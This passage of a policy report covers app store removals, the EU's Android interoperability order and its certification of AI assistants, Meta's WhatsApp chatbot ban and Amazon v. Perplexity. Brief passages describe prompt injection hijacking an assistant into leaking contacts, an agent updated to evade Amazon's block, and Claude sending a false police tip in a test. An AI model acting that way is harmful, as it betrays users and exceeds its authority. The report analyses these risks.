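A government could also threaten app stores with large fines for carrying a foreign AI assistant, as happened with TikTok. Such fines are much easier to collect from stores than from a developer abroad. A government that can choose when to enforce them also gains influence over the stores on unrelated matters.

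### ICEBlock and a same-day removal

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people report sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers and warned users within five miles. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, released it in April 2025, and it gained more than a million users. The app did not use AI, but its removal shows how the stores respond to political demands.

On October 2, 2025, Bondi announced that her department had contacted Apple that day to demand ICEBlock's removal and that Apple had complied. Apple said it had received information from law enforcement about safety risks. In September a gunman had attacked an ICE building in Dallas, and officials claimed he had used such apps to track officers. Aaron said ICEBlock shared only what people could see in public, much as navigation apps warn of police speed checks.

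No court had ordered the removal, and Bondi did not cite a law that required it. Apple relied on its own rule against "objectionable content", and 9to5Mac says it was widely criticized for doing so. ICEBlock had never been available on Google Play, but Google removed similar apps, citing its own policies. In December, Aaron sued Bondi and other officials, but not Apple, for violating his right to free speech.

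### What the stores could reach

| Case | Basis for the demand | Effect in the stores | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek in Italy | GDPR | Gone by January 29, 2025 | Installed copies, the website |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | A regulator's recommendation | New downloads suspended from February 15 to April 28, 2025 | Installed copies, the website |
| DeepSeek in Germany | A notice of illegal content | Apparently none | The app and the website |
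| TikTok in the US | A law with fines for stores | Gone from January 18 to February 13, 2025 | Installed copies and the website, after a brief shutdown |
| ICEBlock | A request from the Justice Department | Gone from October 2, 2025 | Installed copies |
| Grok | Apple's own rules and a letter from senators | The app stayed, but Apple rejected updates | All versions, with tighter limits on images |

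None of the removals deleted the app from users' phones. TikTok stopped working for existing users only when the company switched off its service. Once the service resumed, they could watch videos as before, but Apple warned that anyone who deleted the app or moved to a new phone could not download it again. The effect of a removal therefore grows slowly, as people replace their phones and old versions stop working properly.

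Websites were an even larger gap. People could use Grok or DeepSeek in an ordinary browser, and DeepSeek's models were open-weight, so other companies could offer them through their own services. Removing only the Grok app would also have left Grok available inside X, so the senators and UltraViolet asked the stores to remove both apps. Android users could install TikTok without Google's store. Removal was most effective against ICEBlock, because new users had no Android or web version to turn to.

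Apple has some influence over websites too. In an April 2026 letter to Apple, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) pointed out that some "nudify" services, which create sexual images of people from ordinary photographs, let customers log in with an Apple account. If Apple withdrew that option, the services would lose a convenient way to sign people up but could continue to operate.

### Faster than a court, slower than a blocked website

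The stores can act quickly, while lawsuits and legislation can take months. Apple removed ICEBlock within a day of the Justice Department's request. It resolved its dispute over Grok by January 30, three weeks after the senators wrote. Virginia and Oregon did not sue SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, over sexualised images from Grok until late November. The TikTok law came into force nine months after Congress passed it.

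Governments that can order internet providers to block a website may be as fast or faster, as Indonesia and Malaysia were with Grok. But blocking also cuts off people who were using Grok for something else, and many countries require a court order or a specific law before a government can do it.

App stores act sooner when someone has already told them which apps to examine. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 47 nudify apps in Apple's store. Apple responded within days but removed only 24, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. Google suspended several but declined to say how many. Apple had rated one of the apps, DreamFace, suitable for nine-year-olds.

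The group looked again in April and found that Apple's own search suggestions and advertisements were leading people to nudify apps, according to *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026). Android Authority describes a report that found 18 such apps in Apple's store and 20 in Google's, after which Apple removed 15. Google told the site, "When violations of our policies are reported to us, we investigate".

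In July the San Francisco city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, as Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. A day later, Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that Apple had removed several apps. A lawsuit would probably not have produced a result so quickly. But Apple had known about the general problem since at least January, and outsiders were still finding the apps for it.

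### Selective enforcement

heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* reports the criticism that Apple would have been stricter with an individual developer or a start-up. This seems likely. Apple removed two dozen little-known nudify apps within days of the January report, while xAI had several chances to correct Grok.

Some of the difference is arguably justified. A nudify app has almost no legitimate use, so removing it harms few innocent people. Grok also answers questions and helps with writing, and X carries news and public debate, so removing either would hurt the innocent customers Kraakman had in mind. But by this reasoning, a large company gets more time to fix an abuse because so many people use its product, and Grok was producing far more of these images than the specialised sites in Oh's comparison.

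The stores also take a commission on many subscriptions and other digital purchases. Sherman cites a Tech Transparency Project estimate that nudify apps brought Apple and Google $3.9 billion in combined revenue. Her examples of such apps include Grok, which people also use for many other things, so the figure is a poor measure of what the stores earn from abuse. Even so, Apple and Google lose money when they remove a popular app, and critics can't see how much this affects the companies' decisions.

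### Secrecy and political pressure

A private warning can let the developer admit a mistake and correct it without a public fight, and the store doesn't have to announce a threat that it may regret. But because Apple's warning was secret, the people in Grok's pictures couldn't know for months that Apple had found a violation. Other developers couldn't learn what Apple considered an adequate fix, and nobody outside the talks could compare xAI's promises with what its product still did. Apple could have avoided much of this with a short public notice giving the app, the rule and a deadline.

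ICEBlock raises the more serious concern that officials may be tempted to ask a store to remove an app they could not lawfully ban, because the American constitution restricts the government but leaves Apple free to choose what it sells. The Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to stop working with a gun-rights group. It held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it in order to punish someone else's speech.

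It can be hard to tell persuasion from coercion. Bondi used the word "demanding", and her department was suing Apple for allegedly monopolising the smartphone market. Apple had reason to avoid offending her even if nobody mentioned the lawsuit. It may also have believed that officers were in danger. Apple has not published the information it received, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was.

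The problem also arises outside the United States. In October 2019, Apple removed HKmap.live, an app that showed the location of police during the Hong Kong protests, a day after a Chinese state newspaper attacked the company for offering it.

In their letter about Grok, the three senators contrasted Apple and Google's inaction with the companies' quick removal of apps for reporting immigration enforcement, which the senators attributed to pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. The senators were also applying informal pressure, though they had much less power over the companies. They were asking the stores to enforce published rules against images that were probably illegal, whereas ICEBlock's supporters regard the app as lawful speech. Despite these differences, a store that gives in to private requests will find it difficult to accept only the justified ones.

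Due process varied just as widely. TikTok challenged the law in two courts and lost. DeepSeek could appeal the public authorities' orders. Apple gave xAI reasons and several chances to comply. Aaron got an explanation only when Apple removed his app, and short of going to court, he could appeal only to Apple itself. Developers have more protection in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires a store to give reasons for a removal and offer a way to contest it.

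### How Apple's rules changed

Apple has since written some of its handling of Grok into its App Store guidelines. A June 2026 revision lets Apple remove an app until the developer can show improvement, and remove apps whose developers have no plan for dealing with content violations, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Serious or repeated violations can lead to immediate removal and loss of the developer's account.

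On October 16 Apple added rules aimed at sexual deepfakes. As Rechsteiner (2026) explains in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, apps that carry users' content must now actively prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including those made with AI. Under another rule, developers who show reviewers a harmless app and switch on a forbidden feature after approval can lose their accounts as well as the app. Sherman calls the changes the bare minimum and notes that Apple's policies already prohibited nudify apps. Still, the explicit wording makes it harder for a developer to claim that the rules were unclear.

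A rule against hidden features is hard to enforce through review alone. About two weeks later, the magazine Wired revealed a network of more than 400 apps that could create deepfakes. Apple removed 19 that hid deepfake tools behind ordinary functions, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026). On November 25, Apple removed Talkie, an app for conversations with AI characters, over sexual content. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store* (2026) reports that this removal also followed an outside investigation, which found problems involving minors.

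Apple says it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety problems in the past year and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These totals suggest that review catches many problems before they reach the public, but they don't separate AI apps from other software or show how many harmful apps got through. Ossoff had asked for more useful figures, including how many nudify apps Apple had found through its own checks and how many people it employed to look for them.

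Since November 2025 Apple has required developers to get a user's explicit permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI, according to The Hans India's *Apple Tightens App Store Rules*. Early in 2026 Apple also tightened its rules on anonymous chat apps. 9to5Mac speculated that the company might be giving itself a clearer basis for removals like ICEBlock's.

The October revision also extends Apple's control beyond its own store. Apps that enable human trafficking or child exploitation now also face exclusion from alternative distribution, the ways of installing iPhone apps outside the App Store that Apple must allow in places such as the EU.

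## The EU order opening Android to rival assistants

App stores control which AI apps people can install, but installing an assistant doesn't give it the access that Gemini has on an Android phone. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants equal access to 11 Android features. It acted under Article 6(7), the interoperability rule in the Digital Markets Act.

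The Commission issued the order to promote competition, but it also allowed Google to require a certificate before an assistant can use the five most sensitive features. A competition law may therefore have created a safety check on AI agents.

The order is a specification decision, which sets out how a company must carry out a duty it already has. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), this kind of proceeding doesn't examine whether Google broke the law and can't lead to a fine. The decision is still binding, and if Google failed to comply, the Commission could open a separate case and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

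### The 11 features

The Commission divides the features into four groups that roughly follow the steps of a task. The user must be able to call up the assistant (invocation). The assistant then needs information about what the user is doing (context) and ways to act in apps and change settings (actions). Throughout, it needs computing power and permission to keep running (resources).

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Can Google require a certificate? |
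|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press of the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own wake word, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Centralised access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as a booking number during a call | Yes |
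| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Run functions that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate another app in a separate window while the user does something else | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
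| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use models already on the phone, including Google's Gemini Nano | No |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install its own model and share it with other apps | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Finish a task after the user has put the phone away | No |

An assistant that lacks one of these features can lose much of the value of the others. A driver will probably choose an assistant that responds to its name over one that has to be opened from an icon on the screen. An assistant that can fill a shopping basket is not much use if it stops when the screen turns off.

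Structured integration, the formal name for what AppFunctions do on Android, covers Google's own Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone apps. Many people keep much of their personal information in these apps, so an assistant that can't use them is at a serious disadvantage. Other developers can still decide which functions and data to share.

Google has to provide all this for free, on Android phones from every manufacturer, and can't require an assistant to be the phone's default to get access. The European Commission also prohibits Google from making settings unnecessarily cumbersome or adding extra friction for users. When Google adds something new to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services. Phone makers can still choose default apps and sell that placement, so Gemini could keep default placement, one of its main advantages,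 even if Google complies fully.

Most of the changes must arrive with Android 18, by August 1, 2027 at the latest. Google has until Android 19, or August 1, 2028, to let a phone listen for several assistants' wake words at once. A user could then ask one assistant for directions and another to draft an email without changing any settings.

### How an assistant would get a certificate

Suppose a small French company makes an assistant called Robin. From August 2027, Robin could use six of the features without a certificate. People could open it with the home button or its wake word, and with their permission it could hear and see what was happening around the phone. But to book a taxi in another company's app, it would need structured integration or screen automation, and Google can require a certificate for either.

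Google must publish draft certification terms by February 1, 2027, so that the Commission and other companies can comment. Robin's developer might object, for example, that a proposed test would cost too much for a small company. The final terms are due by May 1, when Google must also start accepting applications.

The Commission allows only objective, non-discriminatory conditions related to privacy, security and the integrity of the system. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis by the competition-law scholar Alba Ribera Martínez, quotes some of the wording that Google will have to turn into actual tests:

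- The assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what a user wants and act on it independently.
- It must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include prompt injection.
- Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have a process for checking how well the assistant resists them.

The requirement for advanced reasoning has little to do with safety. A simple assistant that only books taxis could fail it, even though such an assistant might be harder to hijack than one that reads all of a person's email. Services that don't use AI can apply through a separate process.

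Robin's developer could apply to Google or to an independent certifier that Google has approved. The assessment can take no longer than four weeks, which stops Google from delaying a competitor for months. If the developer applied on Monday, May 3, it should have an answer by May 31.

Four weeks is probably enough to try known attacks and examine the company's security procedures, but not to find out how Robin will behave on every app and website its users might visit. The developer could also change the model on its servers the day after the test, which is the same difficulty Apple had with Grok. If Robin had to be retested after every change, a small company would struggle to keep up, but without repeat tests the certificate would gradually go out of date.

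A certificate lets Robin ask for access, but the user still has to agree. Suppose that six months after Robin goes on sale, researchers discover that hidden text in an online menu can make it send the user's contacts to a stranger. Google may temporarily suspend Robin's access to the five features if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm. It's not obvious that a hijacked assistant is engaging in a harmful practice, but Google would presumably argue that it is, and most users would want the suspension.

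Google can also revoke a certificate. Robin's developer could appeal, but the appeal would go to a body that Google appoints. The developer could also complain to the Commission, but a small company might lose many of its customers while it waited for an answer.

### Google's discretion and the earlier order to Apple

Ribera Martínez objects that the scheme gives back to Google some of the control the order was supposed to remove. The five restricted features are roughly the ones rivals need most, because they let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it. A rival can't match Gemini until it has a certificate, and Google writes the tests, approves the independent certifiers and chooses who hears appeals.

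She contrasts this with the Commission's March 2025 order to Apple, which concerned connected devices such as watches and headphones. The Commission held that a gatekeeper can't decide which companies benefit from Article 6(7). It accepted only system integrity as a reason for restrictions, and did not treat security and privacy as separate justifications. It also ruled out conditions based on trust, because nobody outside Apple could verify whether Apple's distrust of another company was justified. The Android conditions on a developer's reputation look a lot like these.

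Ribera Martínez calls this a blatant contradiction, but suggests it may be because the Commission considers AI agents riskier than watches and headphones. That view seems reasonable. Badly made headphones might leak a private notification, but an AI agent might be tricked into making a purchase by text in a restaurant review. Article 6(7) permits security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the system, and what is necessary can differ between products.

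Her concern about supervision is harder to answer. In its April draft, the Commission often told Google to provide a particular API, a documented way for one program to call another. Outside developers can test an API and report it if it doesn't work as described. The final order more often requires a result instead. For example, the draft required Google to create or open an API through which rivals could register the sound of their wake word, while the final order requires only that rivals be able to register it. To check compliance, the Commission may have to measure whether a rival's wake word works as well as "Hey Google".

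One advantage of a requirement based on results is that Google can't satisfy it with an API that works badly. But the Commission needs more engineers to enforce it, and the final order gives outsiders less information than the draft did to help with enforcement. Under the draft, versions of all Google's progress reports, including monthly ones, would have been published. Under the final order, Google has to supply a publishable version automatically only when it finishes a feature. Other reports stay confidential unless the Commission asks for a publishable version.

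A condition that sounds reasonable can make access nearly worthless, as happened with Google's search data. The DMA also requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, and Google has offered to license such data since March 2024. To protect privacy, it included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, which examined the Commission's reasoning in the case, Google's privacy limits removed 90% to 100% of unique searches. Only one company took a licence, and it had acquired just a small sample.

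On the same day as the Android decision, the Commission ordered Google to offer better search data, more than two years after the original programme began. If Google wrote overly strict certification terms, rivals might have to wait just as long for the Commission to correct them. Independent certifiers, the four-week limit and the Commission's chance to comment on the draft make this less likely.

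### Google's security objection

Google thinks the order restricts its control too much. Its first response, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, argued that assistants can already reach Android's features safely because phone makers help vet them. That system depends on a phone maker choosing to work with an assistant, so it does little for a company that none has chosen.

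In August, Kleidermacher and Liderman, two executives responsible for Android security, made a more detailed case in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026). Their strongest objection is that Google can't require a certificate before an app receives continuous input from the microphone, camera and screen. They write that malware authors want exactly this kind of access. The Commission answers that the same rules on consent and user awareness will apply to rivals as to Google.

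The distinction between ambient and stored data is hard to justify. Google can require a certificate before Robin searches data that an app has agreed to share, but not before Robin watches the screen, where the same data may appear without the app's agreement. Reading the screen is also the kind of access that worries Signal.

Kleidermacher and Liderman also object that the order requires a way for users to bypass certification and give any app access to features such as screen automation. A scammer posing as a bank employee could talk a user through the steps. The post quotes Ashwini Rao, who runs the security company Eydle, on "consent fatigue", in which people see so many permission requests that they stop reading them.

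But the bypass lets people use an assistant that Google has rejected unfairly, or one whose developer can't afford the process. Its safety will depend on its design. A warning that users can dismiss with a single tap would stop very few scams, while a one-day wait might stop many, because scammers rely on urgency. Google and the Commission may argue over whether such a wait counts as unnecessary friction.

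Google's complaint about the independent certifiers is less convincing. Kleidermacher and Liderman say these certifiers could let apps use restricted features without any oversight by Google or phone makers, and they want Google to have the final decision on approval, suspension and revocation. But according to Ribera Martínez, Google approves the certifiers, can suspend an assistant and can revoke its certificate. Google seems to lack the power to refuse an assistant that an approved certifier has passed, but giving it that power would defeat much of the purpose of independent certifiers.

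Google competes with the assistants it examines, so it has a reason to fail them. The independent certifiers could have the opposite bias. If applicants pay them, as companies usually do in product testing, the certifiers will have a reason to pass applicants to attract more business. Tuch listed the same weakness in accountants and other traditional gatekeepers. Google's power to withdraw its approval of a careless certifier could therefore be useful, as long as the Commission checks that Google doesn't use it to punish a fair one.

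Much of the evidence in Google's post doesn't measure the risk that the order creates. The post reports that people lost $442 billion to scams in one year and that 44% of people in a survey encounter a mobile scam every day. Scams are a common threat to phone users, but most of them don't need an AI assistant. Prompt injection is more relevant, because deep access increases the damage a hijacked assistant can do. Prompt injection can also affect Gemini, which already has that access.

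Twelve outside security specialists signed the post. Several work for companies that test and certify products, including DEKRA, Applus+ and SGS. They know the subject well, and their employers could also gain from a larger role for certification. The signatories mainly asked the Commission to consult security experts as the work continues, a more modest request than Google's demand for final control.

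Apple sided with Google, its competitor. In a response to the April draft, Apple (2026) warned of accidental recordings by voice-activated assistants and of risks from letting assistants read data and act in apps. Apple also has a stake in this, because it faces similar demands and is keeping Siri AI off iPhones in the EU rather than accept them.

According to a reply to this argument in Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy, the security problems may be real but do not justify control by the incumbent if a less restrictive solution exists. Certification by someone other than Google could be such a solution if the certifiers are competent.

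Google announced on September 29 that it had appealed both orders. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, saying that the orders would "weaken vital security protections on Android". The case went to the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. A Commission decision stays in force during an appeal unless the court grants a request to suspend it. Without a suspension, Google will have to write the certification terms while it argues in court that the order is unlawful.

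### The case for acting early and the case for a public standard

Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, supported the order shortly before the Commission adopted it. Bruegel (2026) argues that people carry one device, so a rival assistant needs access to the phone they already have. It also prefers the DMA to ordinary antitrust cases, which can take ten years to produce a remedy. The Commission's earlier case against Google over Android supports this point, since the Commission opened it in 2015, reached a decision in 2018 and was still defending that decision in court years later. The new proceeding took less than six months, although users will wait another year for the results.

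ChatGPT became the most popular assistant without deep access to any phone, which weakens Bruegel's argument somewhat. But it did so mainly by answering questions and writing text. An agent that carries out tasks on a phone depends far more on the operating system, so ChatGPT's popularity doesn't guarantee that it can compete with Gemini at such tasks.

EPICENTER, a network of European free-market think tanks, was much more critical. Its briefing *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), published in April before the final order, warned that the proceedings could provoke trade retaliation from the United States. It still recommended open access for ordinary app functions, and deep access for assistants certified under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

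Under both the Commission's final order and EPICENTER's proposal, some features are open to everyone and others can require a certificate. The important difference is that under EPICENTER's plan the certification standard would come from public law, which would answer Ribera Martínez's complaint that Google defines the test for its own competitors.

Using the Cyber Resilience Act would have caused other problems. Its main obligations don't apply until December 2027, four months after the Android deadline, and it lets the makers of many ordinary products assess their own compliance. It also deals mainly with security flaws, so an assistant could meet its requirements and still order the wrong medicine because it misunderstood the user. Google's terms could cover such mistakes sooner, but only if Google chooses to include them and can show that they relate to privacy, security or integrity.

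### Why the DMA doesn't cover ChatGPT

The DMA applies to services that the European Commission has designated, including Android. The Commission can therefore regulate Gemini's privileges on Android without designating Gemini itself. It can't regulate ChatGPT this way, because OpenAI doesn't own a designated platform. At the end of 2025 the Commission supervised seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) and 23 of their services, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

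The Digital Markets Act (DMA) lists virtual assistants among the services the Commission can designate, and defines them broadly enough that ChatGPT could qualify. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, normally for three years. ChatGPT almost certainly has enough monthly users. It is less clear how many business users it has, because the law counts businesses that reach customers through the service. OpenAI's move to let companies sell and run their own apps inside ChatGPT makes designation more likely.

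The search-data case offers another possible route. Google argued that chatbots with search functions were virtual assistants and therefore had no right to the data. The Commission decided that they also count as online search engines, according to PPC Land. The DMA allows the Commission to designate services of either type. This reasoning benefited OpenAI, but the Commission could later use it to regulate ChatGPT.

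Researchers disagree about whether the DMA should do more about AI. In their 2024 paper for CERRE, Bostoen and Krämer considered how agents could make it easier to challenge the companies that control devices and app stores. From that perspective, opening Android helps new competitors, and placing heavy duties on those competitors too early could be counterproductive. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, is more sceptical of regulating technology markets in advance. Its researchers have pointed out that ChatGPT succeeded against companies with far more data, which is evidence against the idea that newcomers need help to compete.

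Both views are compatible with leaving ChatGPT undesignated for now, but they lead to different conclusions about Android. ICLE's argument is strongest for chatbots, where newcomers have done well, and weaker for agents on phones, because Google can decide whether a competing agent can press a button in another app.

The European Commission published a report on its review of the DMA on April 28, 2026. Adding a new type of service to the DMA would require legislation, not just a review, but the Commission could already designate ChatGPT as a virtual assistant or search engine. In July it acted through Android under the existing law.

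Designating ChatGPT would not necessarily make it safer either. The DMA would require OpenAI to treat other businesses fairly and give users more choice, but not to test its agents against prompt injection or report their mistakes.

### A limited safety check

The certificate could affect OpenAI even though the DMA doesn't. If OpenAI wants ChatGPT to operate other apps on an Android phone as easily as Gemini does, it may need to show Google or an independent certifier that ChatGPT can resist attacks. That requirement would be a check on one of the most widely used AI products, and Google could quickly withdraw access if something went wrong.

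OpenAI could also avoid certification, because its Dots agents work through connected accounts and don't need Android's screen automation. Such an agent could do as much damage as one on the phone without being certified. Users could also use the bypass to give an uncertified assistant the restricted features.

The largest omission is Gemini, which can use all five restricted features without a certificate because only other companies need one. Google tests Gemini internally, but no independent certifier has to agree with the results. This exemption makes sense in a competition law meant to stop Google from excluding rivals, but it is odd as a safety measure. Gemini has a larger audience than any small assistant that applies, so a flaw in it could affect far more people.

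The tests will also focus on protecting the phone and its user. They may catch an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a menu, but are less likely to catch one that helps its user send a taxi firm thousands of false bookings. The Commission will not learn much about such cases from Google's reports either, which cover progress in building the 11 features.

Still, Robin's developer would have more protection than developers usually get from an app store. It would know the conditions in advance, get a decision within four weeks and be able to choose an examiner other than Google. xAI had no outside examiner to turn to in its dispute with Apple over Grok.

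The scheme therefore works better as a check on how Google treats rivals than as a check on AI agents. Requiring Gemini to pass the same tests, with the same independent certifiers, would improve both checks. The tests would cover the assistant with the most access to Android, and Google would have a reason to avoid unnecessarily hard tests.

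## Whether platforms may shut out other firms' agents

The Android order gives rival assistants better access to the phone, but not to the businesses they contact from it. A messaging service can refuse to carry a competitor's chatbot, as Meta did with WhatsApp in October 2025. A shop can block an agent that tries to buy something, and Amazon has tried to block agents from several companies, including Meta.

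### WhatsApp's ban on chatbots

OpenAI used to offer ChatGPT on WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, an interface that companies such as airlines use to message their customers. On October 15, 2025, Meta changed the terms to ban providers of AI models and general-purpose assistants from using it. An airline could still use AI to answer questions about its flights. The terms were due to take full effect on January 15, 2026. OpenAI said ChatGPT would no longer be available on WhatsApp after that date, which would leave Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant there.

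Meta argued that chatbots were straining a system it had built for customer service, and that AI companies could reach people through app stores and their own websites. Both points are plausible. A general-purpose chatbot probably generates far more messages than an airline's customer service account, and ChatGPT succeeded without depending on WhatsApp. But Meta also had a competing product to promote.

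The Italian Competition Authority was already investigating Meta for building its assistant into WhatsApp when Meta introduced the ban. According to the authority's *A576* (2025), it added the new terms to the case in November and on December 24 ordered Meta to suspend them. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, issued a similar order in January 2026. Meta exempted Italian and Brazilian phone numbers but kept the ban in most other places.

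The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 and warned Meta in February that it might intervene early. On March 4, Meta let other companies' assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission did not accept this, and on June 9 it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October 15.

### Why the Commission acted before finishing its case

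The June order is an interim measure, which applies temporarily while an investigation continues. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission can impose one only if the company appears "at first sight" to be breaking competition law and there is an urgent need to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition.

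On the first condition, the Commission found that WhatsApp appeared to have been dominant among consumer messaging apps in Europe since at least January 2023. It also found that Meta had apparently abused that position by closing an interface it had built for other companies. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* connects this reasoning to the EU court's Android Auto judgment, which concerned Google's refusal to let another company's app work with its software for cars. Under that judgment, a dominant company has less freedom to refuse others access to a platform that it designed for outsiders to use.

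Stopping the harm was urgent because the market for assistants is growing quickly and small companies can still challenge large ones. If people got used to Meta AI during the case, a ruling several years later might come too late, as one did for Netscape.

The Commission treated the fee as equivalent to the ban in practice. It published no calculation with its announcement, but a fee could have this effect if, for example, Meta charged five cents per reply. An airline that sends a customer three messages about a flight would owe only 15 cents. A chatbot that sends someone 20 replies a day would owe about €30 a month for that person, which is more than many people pay for an AI subscription, and most users of assistants pay nothing. Meta AI would not have to pay another company to be on WhatsApp.

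Free access may be too generous if rivals impose large costs on Meta. A fee based on those costs would be fairer, but the Commission would need time to work out what they are. It could also decide that Meta broke no law, in which case Meta will have carried its competitors' traffic without payment. That risk may be one reason the Commission rarely orders interim measures. The WhatsApp order is only its second under Regulation 1/2003, the EU law that sets out how it enforces the antitrust rules. A company that ignores such an order can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

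### How Amazon and Perplexity ended up in court

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which includes an agent, the Assistant, that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon never built an interface for other companies' shopping agents, so the Assistant used the ordinary website.

The companies had already quarrelled over an earlier product. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that this could make it hard for customers to return purchases. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed that Comet's agent was signing in to customers' own accounts and asked Perplexity to make it identify itself. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the agent. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got around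 the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA lets a company sue someone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorisation, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 in losses. Amazon argued in its complaint that trespass is just as unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity called the legal threats bullying.

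On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts until the case was decided. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order a week later, just before it was due to take effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)). The appeals court threw out the order on August 4.

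### Who accesses Amazon's computers

If a customer asks the Assistant to buy batteries, Comet, which runs on the customer's computer, loads a page from Amazon. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction, such as to click a particular button. Comet clicks it, and Amazon receives a request from the customer's computer under the customer's login, without Perplexity's servers ever communicating with Amazon's.

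The Supreme Court had held in 2021 that accessing a computer means entering it or a part of it, such as a folder. The Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity's servers had not accessed Amazon's by that definition. Amazon argued that Perplexity had entered through the Assistant, since its servers send the Assistant instructions. The judges disagreed because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which they took to mean a person. They reasoned that the customer was the person using the Assistant, which is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

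The court had to distinguish its 2016 ruling that a company called Power Ventures was liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. That ruling was mostly about authorisation and hardly discussed access. Power Ventures' own systems had also caused messages to be sent directly on Facebook, as Cooley explains.

The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so courts resolve real ambiguities in favour of the defendant, in this case Perplexity. If Perplexity were an intruder, its customers could also face criminal liability for helping it. The judges doubted that Congress intended this, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). They also considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had said the agent made shopping worse, but customers who chose the agent would probably blame it rather than Amazon for a bad purchase.

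The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the technology blog Educated Guesswork, also sides with users who want to choose their own software, but finds the technical question less clear-cut. Amazon's lawyer had told the judges that the agent stops working without its connection to Perplexity. The post responds that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's computer, and Amazon would object just as much. On the other hand, a developer can update its browser remotely, and could even send instructions unrelated to the user's request. It would then be strange to say that the user was in charge, even though the traffic would still come from the user's computer.

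### A narrow ruling

The court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws, on the evidence so far. The ruling did not give Perplexity a right to use Amazon, and Amazon remained free to block Perplexity's agent if it could recognise it.

The judges declined to "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not reach the question of whether Perplexity had authorisation. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law, and whether a developer with more control over its agent might be the one accessing the website. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

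The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents use. If an agent runs in its developer's data centre and contacts Amazon from there, the developer would have much less protection under this ruling. The ruling also would not obviously help a developer whose agent acts without a user's instruction, as Claude did when it sent the false police tip during Anthropic's automated test.

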